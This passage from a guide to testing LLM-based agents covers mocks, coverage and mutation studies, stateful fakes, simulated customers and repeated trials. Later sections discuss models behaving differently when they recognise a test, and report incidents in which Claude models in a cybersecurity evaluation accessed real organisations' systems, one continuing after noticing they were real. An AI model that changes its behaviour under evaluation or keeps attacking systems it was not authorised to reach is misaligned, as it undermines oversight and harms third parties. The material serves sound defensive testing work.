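Checking traces requires supporting code because a long conversation produces many records. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) describe the code their teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services use. It follows OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. Each turn of the conversation produces one trace, and each model call, tool call or other operation in that turn adds an entry with its times and details. Helper functions search these entries, so a test can check in one line that a particular tool ran with a particular input.

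One of their tests concerns an agent that helps drivers. A customer gives his new phone number and asks the agent to update his record. The test checks that the agent fetched his record and then called the update tool with the new number. The wording of the agent's answer doesn't matter, so the same check works when the customer writes in German or Chinese.

Kohl and colleagues also mix scripted and real model replies. In a test about winter tyres, a mock controls the start of the conversation, in which the agent asks permission to diagnose the vehicle and scans it. The real model then takes over, and the test checks that the agent looks for appointments and books one for the right reason. Scripting the start is a quick way to reach a late point in a conversation. But the real model's replies can vary, so a single pass is much weaker evidence than a pass in a fully scripted test.

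Kohl and colleagues warn against mocking too much. If every component in an integration test is a mock, the test doesn't show how the real components work together. They report that their methods made tests faster to run and failures easier to trace, but acknowledge that this evaluation is qualitative. They did not compare teams that used the methods with teams that didn't. Their tests covered 96% of the driver agent's code, but the measured code was only 136 statements long.

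### What developers test

Hasan and colleagues studied how open-source developers test agents. They collected tests from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them, then read a sample of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests. About 24% of the framework tests and 21% of the application tests used a stand-in for a real component, and 14.5% and 10%, respectively, checked which calls a mock had received.

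In a survey by Hasan and colleagues, more than 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went to the part that plans with a language model, and only about 1% of tests dealt with prompts. They call this an inversion of effort, which seems too harsh for unit tests, since these are supposed to concentrate on ordinary code. The survey also counted only Python functions that followed the usual naming rules for tests, so it would have missed evaluations of the model that developers kept elsewhere.

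The figure for prompts is more worrying. A mock with fixed replies gives the same answer whatever the prompt contains, so harness tests that use one cannot show that a new prompt has made the agent worse, and the survey found few other tests that could.

Tests of security, performance and resilience are also rare. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that only 7 to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects address such requirements, and most of those concern security. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) similarly found that 157 agent projects concentrated on basic functionality and on restricting high-risk actions. Some of the missing tests would be easy to write. For example, a tester could make the mock payment tool time out and check that the harness finds out whether the payment went through.

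### Measuring how much of the harness the tests reach

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the projects' own tests for ten popular open-source agents and measured how much of the code those tests exercised, which surveys that count types of test cannot show. They paid special attention to what they call LLM-dependent harness code.

A statement in the harness is LLM-dependent if it depends, directly or through other statements, on the output of a model call. It may use data from the model, as the refund cap does when it reads the proposed amount, or the model's output may determine whether it runs at all, as with the call to the payment tool. Code that loads the payment provider's password is not LLM-dependent. The researchers built a program that marks every model call in a project and follows the resulting values through the code. On average, 22% of an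 agent's lines and 32% of its branches were LLM-dependent.

They used three measures of test quality:

- Line coverage is the share of lines that at least one test runs.
- Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of the code's decisions that the tests exercise. The cap has two outcomes, refuse and allow, so a suite that only ever proposes 64 dollars covers half of them.
- The mutation score is the share of deliberately inserted faults that the tests detect. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small change, and reruns the tests. A fault counts as detected if a test that passed on the original fails on the changed copy.

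For the cap, one such fault would change "more than 200 dollars" to "200 dollars or more". Tests at 64 and 250 dollars give full branch coverage but miss this fault. A test at exactly 200 dollars detects it. Some inserted changes don't affect what the program does, so even an excellent suite may score below 100%.

The results for LLM-dependent code, rounded to whole percentages, were as follows.

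| Agent | Tests in the project | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 595 | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 549 | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 2,352 | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 2,646 | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | 489 | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| Browser Use | 869 | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| SWE-agent | 90 | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| PR-Agent | 478 | 27% | 26% | 17% |
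| GPT Researcher | 47 | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 75 | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average | | 44% | 41% | 34% |

On average, the tests missed about two-thirds of the inserted faults. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without failing. Catching the second group requires tests that check the results more carefully, because tests that merely run the code would still pass.

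Coverage varies too much between projects for the averages to describe a typical one. RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, has almost no tests for its LLM-dependent code, while Kimi Code, a coding assistant, has tests for most of its own. Xiong and colleagues also present LLM-dependent code as especially neglected, but the evidence is mixed. Line coverage of this code was lower than that of the whole project in eight of the ten agents, but its branch coverage was higher on average (41% against 37%). Developers seem to undertest the whole harness, including the part that handles the model's output.

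The researchers then read a random sample of 700 decisions in the LLM-dependent code. The tests exercised every outcome of 26% of the decisions and some outcomes of another 25%, but never reached the remaining 50%.

How thoroughly developers had tested a decision depended on its purpose. Checks that enforce a policy, like the refund cap, were tested best, with 15 of the 30 in the sample fully covered. The tests fully covered 38% of the decisions about handling tool calls, 18% of those about recovering from errors, and 14% of those that control the order of the agent's work. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because a schema lists the permitted arguments. To test error recovery, the tester has to recreate the conversation and state that led to the error.

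Tests that score high on these measures would still miss some faults. Huo and colleagues argue that code coverage misses much of what matters in an agent, such as the sequence of tools it chooses, and that no accepted standard exists for when an agent's tests are sufficient. Even in the small example of the refund cap, tests at 200 and 250 dollars cover both outcomes and would detect the inserted fault described above, but they would not reveal that two refunds of 150 dollars get through. Coverage and mutation scores only concern existing code, and this code has no check on the total.

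### Why mocks must follow the contracts

All ten projects in the study use mocks extensively, so mocks alone cannot explain why Kimi Code did so much better than the others. Xiong and colleagues note that this extensive mocking agrees with *Tangent*, another 2026 study of agent testing, by Pan, Stennett and colleagues.

Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's results to how well its mocks reproduce what the real components send each other. A model's reply passes through several parts of a harness, and each part needs particular fields, state and order of events. If a mocked reply lacks a required field, the parser rejects it and the test never reaches the code that runs after the parser. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers that build complete replies for common situations, such as a tool call or the end of a turn. They also wrote fake models that produce valid sequences of replies,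 and small local web servers that stand in for the provider.

Those servers probably matter a great deal, because 29% of the decisions in the sample of 700 concerned converting a provider's response into the harness's own format. A mock that replaces the model inside the harness, as TestModel does, can bypass this conversion code. A fake server sends its reply over the same route as the real provider, so the test includes the conversion.

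For contrast, the researchers describe OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with many more tests. It also has many mocks but no shared system for building them, so developers have to set up a valid situation again for each test. The explanation is plausible, but two projects are weak evidence for it. OpenClaw has about five times as much code as Kimi Code, and it scores above the average for the ten agents on all three measures.

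HarnessTester, a tool that Xiong and colleagues built, is a better test of the idea. It finds LLM-dependent code that no test reaches and has a language model, GPT-5-mini in their experiments, write tests for it. The tool gives the model instructions listing the kinds of contract that a test must respect, and a search function to retrieve the definition of any class or function it needs to imitate. If the code under test expects an "action" object, for example, the model can look up which fields an action must have.

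The researchers collected 250 bugs that the existing tests had missed and that developers of the ten agents had already fixed. They told each test-writing tool which function or class contained the bug, but not what was wrong with it. A bug counted as detected if a generated test failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code, and a person confirmed that the test had exposed the same bug. HarnessTester detected 43 of the 250 bugs, but only 15 without its contract support. The best existing tools, CoverUp for Python and Qodo Cover for TypeScript, detected 2 between them.

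Comparing 43 with 15 is more informative, because the two versions differ only in their contract support. The existing tools are designed for general software, so their poor result may be partly due to other differences in how they work. Although 43 is far better than 2, HarnessTester still missed 83% of the bugs after the researchers had told it where to look.

Some of its tests raised false alarms, often because the tests themselves broke a contract. One test left a required command field out of a tool call and expected the code to fall back on a default that no contract specified. The second refund script also omits a field, but it is valid because the test expects what the harness's contract specifies. A real model can omit the amount, and the harness must then return an error and run nothing. A tester can therefore script any reply that a model could send, as long as the reply enters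 the code where real replies do and the test checks only for behaviour that a contract specifies.

A mock written by a language model can run without errors and still behave differently from the component it replaces. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separately scores whether these mocks run and whether they behave like the original component.

HarnessTester also exposed 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Browser Use saves a history of its actions to a file and is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with placeholders first. The code did this for text, and for text inside a list, but it left a list inside another list unchanged. The generated test put a fake credential in such a nested list, saved the history and found the credential in the file.

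To reach this bug, the test had to build a valid action, put it in a valid model output, and put that in a valid history. Neither CoverUp nor the version of HarnessTester without contract support reached it. The model behaves correctly here, since a table of values is a normal argument for a tool. Even repeated trials with a real model would have missed the leak unless somebody had inspected the saved file.

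Xiong and colleagues evaluated their own tool on bugs they had assembled, and they judged the detections themselves. The agents' developers confirmed 69 of the 88 new bugs, which provides some independent support. Another 11 were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. The researchers have released their benchmark and code, so others can check the rest of the evaluation.

### What a pass shows

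Passing a test with a mocked model shows that the harness responds correctly to the scripted replies. This is strong evidence that the harness enforces a rule about what may run. The shop wants the cap to stop a 250-dollar refund no matter how it was proposed, and the test shows that it does.

These tests provide evidence only about the replies that somebody thought to script. The shop can add to the scripts over time, based on failures in live use. Kohl and colleagues suggest starting from a customer's complaint. The developer takes the input from the recorded trace, writes a test that reproduces the failure, and then changes the code until the test passes. The test stays in the suite to catch the same failure if it recurs.

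Tests with a mocked model can't show which replies the real model will give, however many scripts they use. Donheiser (2026), in *Behavioral Testing for Agents*, describes an imagined update after which an agent searches the web every time a user says hello. All the unit tests pass, because the code runs each search correctly and the mock never proposes a needless one. Similarly, a rewritten prompt could lead the refund agent to propose 250 dollars in half its conversations. The cap would block each proposal and every test in this section would still pass, but half the shop's customers would have to wait for a person to handle their refunds.

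## Testing the real model with mocked tools and simulated users

A tester has to call the real model to find out how it replies, but the shop can't let an unproven agent pay real refunds to real customers. It therefore reverses the setup it used to test the harness, keeping the real model, prompt and harness but using mocked tools and a simulated customer.

The model's only information about the shop is its context, so it responds to whatever the mocked tools return. A careless mock can cause a failure that would never occur in live use, or hide one that would. A mock must also keep the real tool's name, description and parameter list, because the model uses them to choose tools. Huo and colleagues argue that mocks for agents should reproduce the effects of a tool's description as well as the tool's behaviour.

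### Six ways to replace a tool

The usual choices, roughly in order of realism and cost, are as follows.

| Replacement | In the refund agent | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canned response | The payment tool always returns "paid" | The model's next action from a chosen point | The reply ignores the model's request and its earlier actions |
| Recorded response | Saved replies from a real conversation about the kettle | How the model handles real data, oddities included | It has no reply to a call that nobody recorded |
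| Stateful fake | A small program with its own orders and ledger | Whole conversations and the state they leave behind | It behaves as its programmer thinks the service behaves |
| Tool imitated by a language model | A second model reads each call and writes a plausible reply | Behaviour with many tools that nobody has time to program | It can invent orders and lose track of changes |
| Sandboxed copy | The shop's order system on a test server, and a test account with the payment provider | Real error codes, limits and delays | Test data is tidier than live data, and the copy may still have a connection to live systems |
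| Live service | Real orders, read-only or with tiny payments | How the service behaves today | Nobody can repeat the same conditions, and mistakes have real effects |

The order is only rough. Imitating a tool with a language model usually takes less work than programming a stateful fake, and the result is often less accurate. *Gecko* (2026), which proposes a form of this imitation, acknowledges that hand-written tools are precise within their intended uses but hard to extend.

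Canned responses are enough for testing a single decision. For example, if the shop's policy allows refunds for 30 days, the tester can have a mocked tool return a record of an order delivered 400 days ago and see what the model proposes next. This test uses few enough resources to repeat many times, which matters because one run of a learned component is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

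Tests can use live services instead of mocked tools, but live services change without warning. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare simulated web services with real ones but could not use an existing benchmark's queries because many of the services had disappeared. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 355 papers, found that controlled evaluations are common but evidence from real work or sustained operation is more limited.

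### Why recordings fail and stateful fakes don't

Suppose the shop records a good conversation about the kettle. The model looks up order 5512, receives a record showing a payment of 64 dollars and no refund, proposes the refund and receives the reply "paid". The shop then rewrites the prompt and replays the conversation. After the refund, the model now looks up the order again to confirm the payment.

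The recording contains only one look-up, from before the refund. If the replay returns that result again, it still shows no refund, and the model may reasonably conclude that the refund failed and propose another. The tester would then see an attempted double refund that the real look-up tool would not have caused. If the replay stops instead, the tester avoids this false result but learns nothing about the rest of the conversation.

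Stopping is the better default when a replay departs from its recording. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording and replaying agents, ends a replay when a call has no recorded response, when a call does not match the recording, or when a recorded response goes unused.

Such mismatches can occur even with the same prompt. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet handled a trade record with a negative price three times and decided to quarantine it each time. On the first run, it checked earlier fixes twice and then called a tool to escalate the case to a person. On the other two runs, it checked earlier fixes three times and did not escalate. A strict replay of the first run would have stopped at the second call of either later run, even though the decision was the same.

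A stateful fake avoids the problem because it calculates each reply from its current state. It has a table of orders and a ledger, and a refund adds an entry to the ledger. When the model looks up order 5512 again, the fake returns a record that includes the 64-dollar refund. The answers stay consistent however many times the model looks up the order. Before the next test, the tester restores the original tables from a saved copy.

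The fake also provides a simple oracle. Whatever path the conversation took, the tester can check that the ledger ends with exactly one refund of 64 dollars for order 5512. The tester can also make the fake fail, for example by having it move the money and then return no response. Huo and colleagues note that agent frameworks rarely offer a way to inject such faults.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on fake versions of Gmail, Slack, and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, each with its own database. Agents were given 44 tasks and scored by comparing the databases before and after. In the 24 safety tasks, a harmful action earned a negative score and doing nothing earned zero. When agents had the full set of extra instructions, they succeeded on 39 to 64% of ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions at rates of 7 to 33%. The tasks were designed to catch unsafe actions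 such as forwarding confidential data and deleting protected emails, which should be discovered before an agent is given a real account.

Recordings are still useful for narrower questions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes giving a new model the tool results from an old investigation and comparing its conclusions with the old model's at each step. That is a fair way to compare how two models interpret the same evidence, but it can't show whether the new model would have gathered different evidence.

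*Chronicle* (2026) describes a more flexible method, in which a tester chooses which calls run live and which the system answers from the recording. The method is faithful only when a component's output depends entirely on its recorded input. This excludes components that read a clock or a database, such as the order look-up.

A sandboxed copy also keeps track of state, but it may not behave the same way twice. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat 111 recorded runs of coding agents exactly, of which only 80 gave identical results. The others typically diverged because a command printed something unpredictable, such as a random token, and the median first difference came at step 26. A test that compares every line of output would therefore raise false alarms even if the model behaved identically.

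### How well language models imitate tools

Writing a stateful fake takes time, and some agents have hundreds of tools. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early system that used a language model to imitate tools. Li and colleagues list ToolEmu as covering 311 tools in their comparison of ClawsBench with other benchmarks.

The main danger is that the imitating model will make something up. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs the model to reuse results from a reference conversation if they exist, and otherwise to generate reasonable ones. Inventing results may be acceptable for training an agent, but it is risky for testing one. If the refund agent misreads order 5512 as 5521, the real tool would return an error or the wrong order. An imitation might invent an order for a suitable kettle, and the test would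 pass despite the agent's mistake.

*SynthTools* (2025) reduces this risk by giving the imitating model data about the current state of the task. The model must then update that state correctly after each call, which is difficult.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability using 400 tool calls from 167 programmed environments. For each call, a model received the complete current state and the tool's source code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the state. The study compared the predictions of seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the results of running the code.

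Every model got the resulting state right at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something. With a single change, the models were right in 36 to 72% of cases, but with five changes none exceeded 4%.

The replies were often correct even when the predicted state was wrong. Liu and colleagues looked at calls with at least three changes where the predicted state was wrong. For four of the models, 50 to 64% of the replies to these calls were still exactly right. In the refund agent, the imitated tool would correctly return "paid" but fail to record the refund, so the next look-up could contradict that reply.

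The test was strict because a single wrong field counted as a failure, and no model could predict some fields, such as a timestamp taken from the clock. Some groups of calls were also very small, and the models ran without extended reasoning, so newer models with reasoning may do better. But the test was also generous because it supplied the correct state before every call, whereas a model imitating a tool in a long conversation has to build on its own earlier mistakes. The models also had the tool's source code, and a tester who has that code can run the tool instead of imitating it.

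Training a model on real replies helps simulate a tool when its source code is not available. Guo and colleagues trained a small model, MirrorAPI, on 95,272 pairs of requests and responses, some of them synthetic, covering more than 7,000 web services. They then used an embedding model to score how close its replies were in meaning to real ones, with 100 being identical.

| Requests | MirrorAPI | GPT-4o with a prompt |
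|---|---|---|
| To services in the training data | 89–94 | 53–56 |
| To other services, successful | 70 | 63 |
| To other services, unsuccessful | 94 | 36 |

MirrorAPI was only slightly better than GPT-4o at imitating successful replies from unfamiliar services. The large difference on unsuccessful requests matters more to testers, because they can't see how an agent recovers from a realistic error if the mock never produces one.

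Guo and colleagues also ran several agents on 158 queries, first with real services, then with imitations of them by GPT-4o and by MirrorAPI. The agents succeeded about as often with MirrorAPI as with the real services, but significantly less often with GPT-4o's imitations. So a poor imitation can make an agent look worse than it is. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably imitate tools better.

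MirrorAPI has two weaknesses as a test environment. The researchers did not model connection failures, and they removed real responses that contradicted a service's documentation. Those responses are among the most useful to include in a test, because a programmer who has read the documentation won't expect them.

For the refund agent, the payment and look-up tools should be stateful fakes, since both depend on an accurate record of what has already happened. Imitation is better suited to read-only tools, such as web search, and to early exploration.

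### Testing the mock against the real service

A mock can satisfy the written contract and still differ from the service it replaces. To find the differences, the shop can send the same requests to both and compare the results. The comparison should cover the fields in each reply, their types, the error codes and the effects on later requests.

Li and colleagues did this for the ClawsBench fakes. They recorded 169 pairs of requests and responses from real accounts and wrote 328 conformance tests for the fakes. In the process, they found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug in the fakes and documented 65 quirks of the real services. The fakes had these bugs even though the programmers were trying to copy well-documented services, so a quickly written fake of a small payment provider probably has plenty of mistakes too.

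The provider's test account and the fake must start from the same state. If order 5512 exists only in the test account, the replies will differ even if the fake's logic is correct. *MCP-Persona* (2026) works out the starting state from each recorded real interaction and loads it into the simulated tool before comparing it with the real one.

Suppose the comparison shows that the provider sometimes returns "pending" for a refund and confirms it an hour later, while the fake always returns "paid". The shop should add the pending state to the fake and then test how the agent explains the delay to customers. It should rerun the comparison regularly, because the provider may change its service. The provider's test account is also only a copy of the live service, so the shop should occasionally compare the account's responses with live logs.

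### Simulated customers

Paying people to play the customer in thousands of refund conversations is expensive, so testers often use a second language model instead. Tau-bench, a well-known benchmark, does this for customer-service tasks at a shop and an airline. It gives the simulated customer a goal and some facts, such as which item to return, and gives the agent tools and a policy. It scores the agent mainly on the final state of the database.

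Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested whether simulated customers are a good substitute for real people. They had 451 people play the customer in tau-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

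The simulated customers were easier to serve. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%. Simulators also tended to give more details at once and complain less when something went wrong. A real customer might write "kettle broken, want my money back" and leave the agent to ask for an order number, while a simulated one might include the number, the delivery date and an apology.

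The researchers combined behaviour, task outcomes and customers' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt that used the findings to ask for more human behaviour made some habits more human but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study on tau-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A shop that changed its simulator between two tests could easily mistake such a rise for an improvement in its agent.

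They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With Americans it was 45.2%. The difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

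Some of the first difference is probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

The simulator also represented some customers better than others. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was about 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%), which a shop could miss if it tested only with simulated customers.

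Other problems come from the simulator's instructions. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), tau-bench's simulated customer ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. An agent that asks six unnecessary questions might lose a real customer but still pass this test.

The simulated user can also break its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, and reports that in nearly a quarter of successful tau-bench conversations the simulated user broke its instructions, for example by leaking information or inventing facts. Testers tend to investigate failures, so they could easily overlook violations that helped the agent succeed.

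A tougher simulator is not necessarily more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work by Naous and colleagues in which models trained on real users' messages made assistants look substantially worse, and interprets this as exposing hidden weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often with four specialised simulators than with people. But these simulators scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index, and the researchers attribute the agents' failures to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. For example, an agent will fail a task if the simulated customer asks to return the wrong item.

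How much these faults matter depends on what the shop wants to find out. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels: whether a simulator supports reliable comparisons between agents, whether simulated customers resemble real ones as a population, and whether individual conversations look right. To choose between two main models, the shop mostly needs reliable comparisons. To estimate how many customers will get a wrong refund, it also needs a realistic mix of simulated customers.

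The shop should give its simulated customers limited patience and let them leave, check their messages for leaked or invented information, and try more than one simulator. It should then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. If one agent outperforms another both in simulation and with people, the larger simulated test becomes more credible.

People are also needed to judge success. In the same study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench marked as failures to be successful. They judged 33% of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The automatic score requires one particular final state. A check that accepted only a refund for the cracked kettle would have the same problem, since the shop's policy also permits other responses.

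### When the model recognises the test

Unlike the refund cap, a language model may behave differently in a test than in live use, because it can pick up signs that a conversation is a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model is more careful during tests, the shop will underestimate how often the model makes wrong refunds in live use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often recognise evaluations. Their benchmark uses transcripts from current safety evaluations and from ordinary use to measure how well a model distinguishes the two and how easy each evaluation is to detect.

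Measured rates of test recognition depend heavily on the method. The choice of model that produced the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the results and could change which models ranked highest. A prompt that worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another, so a low score with one prompt is weak evidence that a model can't recognise tests.

A model may also recognise a test when asked without behaving differently because of it. The shop can check for a change in behaviour more directly by running the same cases in two environments. In the first, the customer is called Test User, the order number is 1234 and the payment tool's replies contain the word "mock". The second has varied names, untidy order histories and replies in the provider's real format. If the agent makes fewer wrong refunds in the first, the signs of a test are probably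 affecting it. If there is no difference, the model may be unaffected or may have recognised both as tests, so the shop should also compare its test results with a sample of live conversations.

Several researchers are trying to make test environments harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each tool result in a coding session came from a real tool or another model. With a second prompt, the model judges which of two transcripts of the same task involved a real environment. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) applies a similar test to simulated customers. A judge sees one human and one simulated conversation, in both orders, and tries to pick the human one. If the simulator were perfect, the judge would do no better than chance.

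These judges can help the shop find obvious giveaways, such as an overly polite customer. But the model under test may respond to different signs, so it may still detect a simulation that the judge does not.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. This happened during security evaluations that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in July 2026. One model saw that its systems showed a date in 2026 and took this as evidence that the environment was staged, but the date was correct.

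### When the test reaches real systems

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to break into fictional systems and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the environment.

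In most cases the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. One continued in all four of its runs after recognising this, one concluded that it was still in a simulation, and one eventually stopped. Three incidents are far too few to compare the models, but they show that a tester can't rely on a model to notice a missing barrier and stop.

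Anthropic, which was assessing its own models, considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' aims match what people intend). It acknowledges that one model's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour. Neither company knew about the open connection until the review, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

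A refund agent is much less dangerous, but the same kind of mistake could make it pay real money or email real customers during a test. Realistic test data makes this harder to notice, because a real customer's record looks just like a good fake. Anthropic lists several precautions that it and its partner could have taken, and most of them apply to the shop:

- Check every network path before testing. From inside the test environment, a script should try to reach the live payment service and an ordinary website, and the test should start only if both attempts fail. The shop should repeat this whenever someone changes the environment.
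- Watch the logs while tests run, and stop automatically if a call goes to an address outside an approved list.
- Read transcripts and network logs from successful runs too. An agent that completes its task using a live service looks like a success in the final score.
- Tell the model which systems it may use. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents, but a prompt cannot replace a network block.

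The shop should also keep live passwords and payment keys out of the test environment, so that a call to the real provider fails even if it gets past the network block. Addresses for simulated customers should come from domains reserved for testing, because an invented domain may belong to someone. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. If an outside company runs the tests, the contract should name who checks the isolation, and the shop should ask to see the results of that check before the first run.

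## Measuring a learned component by repeated trials

Once the test environment is sealed off from live systems, the shop can let the real model handle the complaint about the cracked kettle. Suppose the agent correctly looks up the order and refunds 64 dollars. An agent that gets this complaint wrong one time in five would pass this test 80% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence that the agent is good. One failure is also weak evidence that the agent is bad, because an agent that is right 99% of the time will sometimes fail.

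A learned component may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so the tester has to estimate its success rate from repeated trials. The refund cap's test needs only one run, because the code does the same thing every time.

### Why the same test gives different results

The most familiar cause of varying output is sampling, the random draw that picks each token. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable but often doesn't. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the same query can produce inconsistent outputs even at temperature zero.

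One reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. A computer that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and get 100 again. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 101. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds up the numbers inside the model. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. In an agent, that token might be part of a tool's name, and everything after it may then differ.

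The shop can't control how its provider groups requests, so it can't remove this variation by changing its own settings. It also shouldn't test at temperature zero if the live agent runs at another temperature, because it would be measuring a different agent.

Sampling and rounding make individual runs differ, and averaging over more runs reduces their effect. But if the provider changes the model, the success rate itself can change. *AgentAssay* gives an imagined example in which an agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after an unannounced model update. A thousand trials on Monday would not have predicted the drop. The shop should request a fixed model version if the provider offers one, record the version with every result, and rerun a small set of tasks on a schedule.

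The measured success rate can also change when the agent has not. If a tester adds 20 difficult fraud attempts to the test set, the rate will probably fall. A new simulated customer or judge can also change it. The shop should therefore keep versions of the test set, the simulated customer and the judge, and rerun the old agent whenever one of them changes.

### Sampling the tasks and fixing the threshold

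The shop first needs to define success. It might count a conversation as a success if the ledger ends in a state the policy permits, the agent breaks no rules along the way, and its last message to the customer accurately describes what happened.

The tasks should come from the agent's usage profile, which is the distribution of inputs it receives in live use. The shop could draw 500 conversations at random from the last three months and replace the personal details. If 2% of customers attempt fraud, this sample will contain only about ten attempts, too few for a reliable measurement. The shop can draw another 100 fraud attempts, report their result separately, and give them a combined weight of 2% in the overall rate. It should also keep the test conversations away from whoever writes the prompt, because a prompt adjusted until it handles those conversations will probably do worse on new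 ones.

Before the first run, the shop should write down the threshold, the number of trials and the rule for deciding. Otherwise it will be tempted to rerun a disappointing test. Suppose the agent must succeed on at least 19 of 20 tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 90% passes this test 39% of the time. If the shop allows three attempts, each with new tasks, and keeps the best result, the same agent passes 77% of the time.

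### Choosing an oracle

Four kinds of oracle are useful for a learned component.

| Oracle | Example for the refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact state check | The ledger ends with one refund of 64 dollars for order 5512 | False statements to the customer; it also rejects permitted outcomes that nobody listed |
| Property that must always hold | No refund goes to a card that did not pay for the order | An agent that refuses everyone never breaks it |
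| Metamorphic relation | The same complaint under another name gets the same outcome | An agent that makes the same mistake both times satisfies it |
| Language model as judge | A second model reads the policy and the conversation and decides whether the reply was accurate | Whatever the judge gets wrong |

Ordinary code can apply the state check and most of the properties cheaply and consistently, so the shop should use these checks wherever they fit. They still need a correct answer key. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, reports that tau-bench contains grading errors. These errors made agents look overconfident because some answers they were rightly sure of were marked wrong. Nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success when the researchers used only tasks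 with verified answers.

Checking properties over the whole conversation can reveal failures that don't show in the final score. The Princeton researchers had a language model compare full tau-bench transcripts with written rules and quote its evidence for each violation. For every model they tested, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

A metamorphic relation is a statement about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. It helps when nobody can say exactly what the right output is. The shop may not know whether a customer with a scratched toaster deserves a refund or a replacement, but changing her name should not change the output. Other relations require the output to change. Under the shop's 30-day limit, moving the delivery date from 29 to 31 days ago should turn an approval into a refusal. Checking this relation catches an agent that refunds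 everybody.

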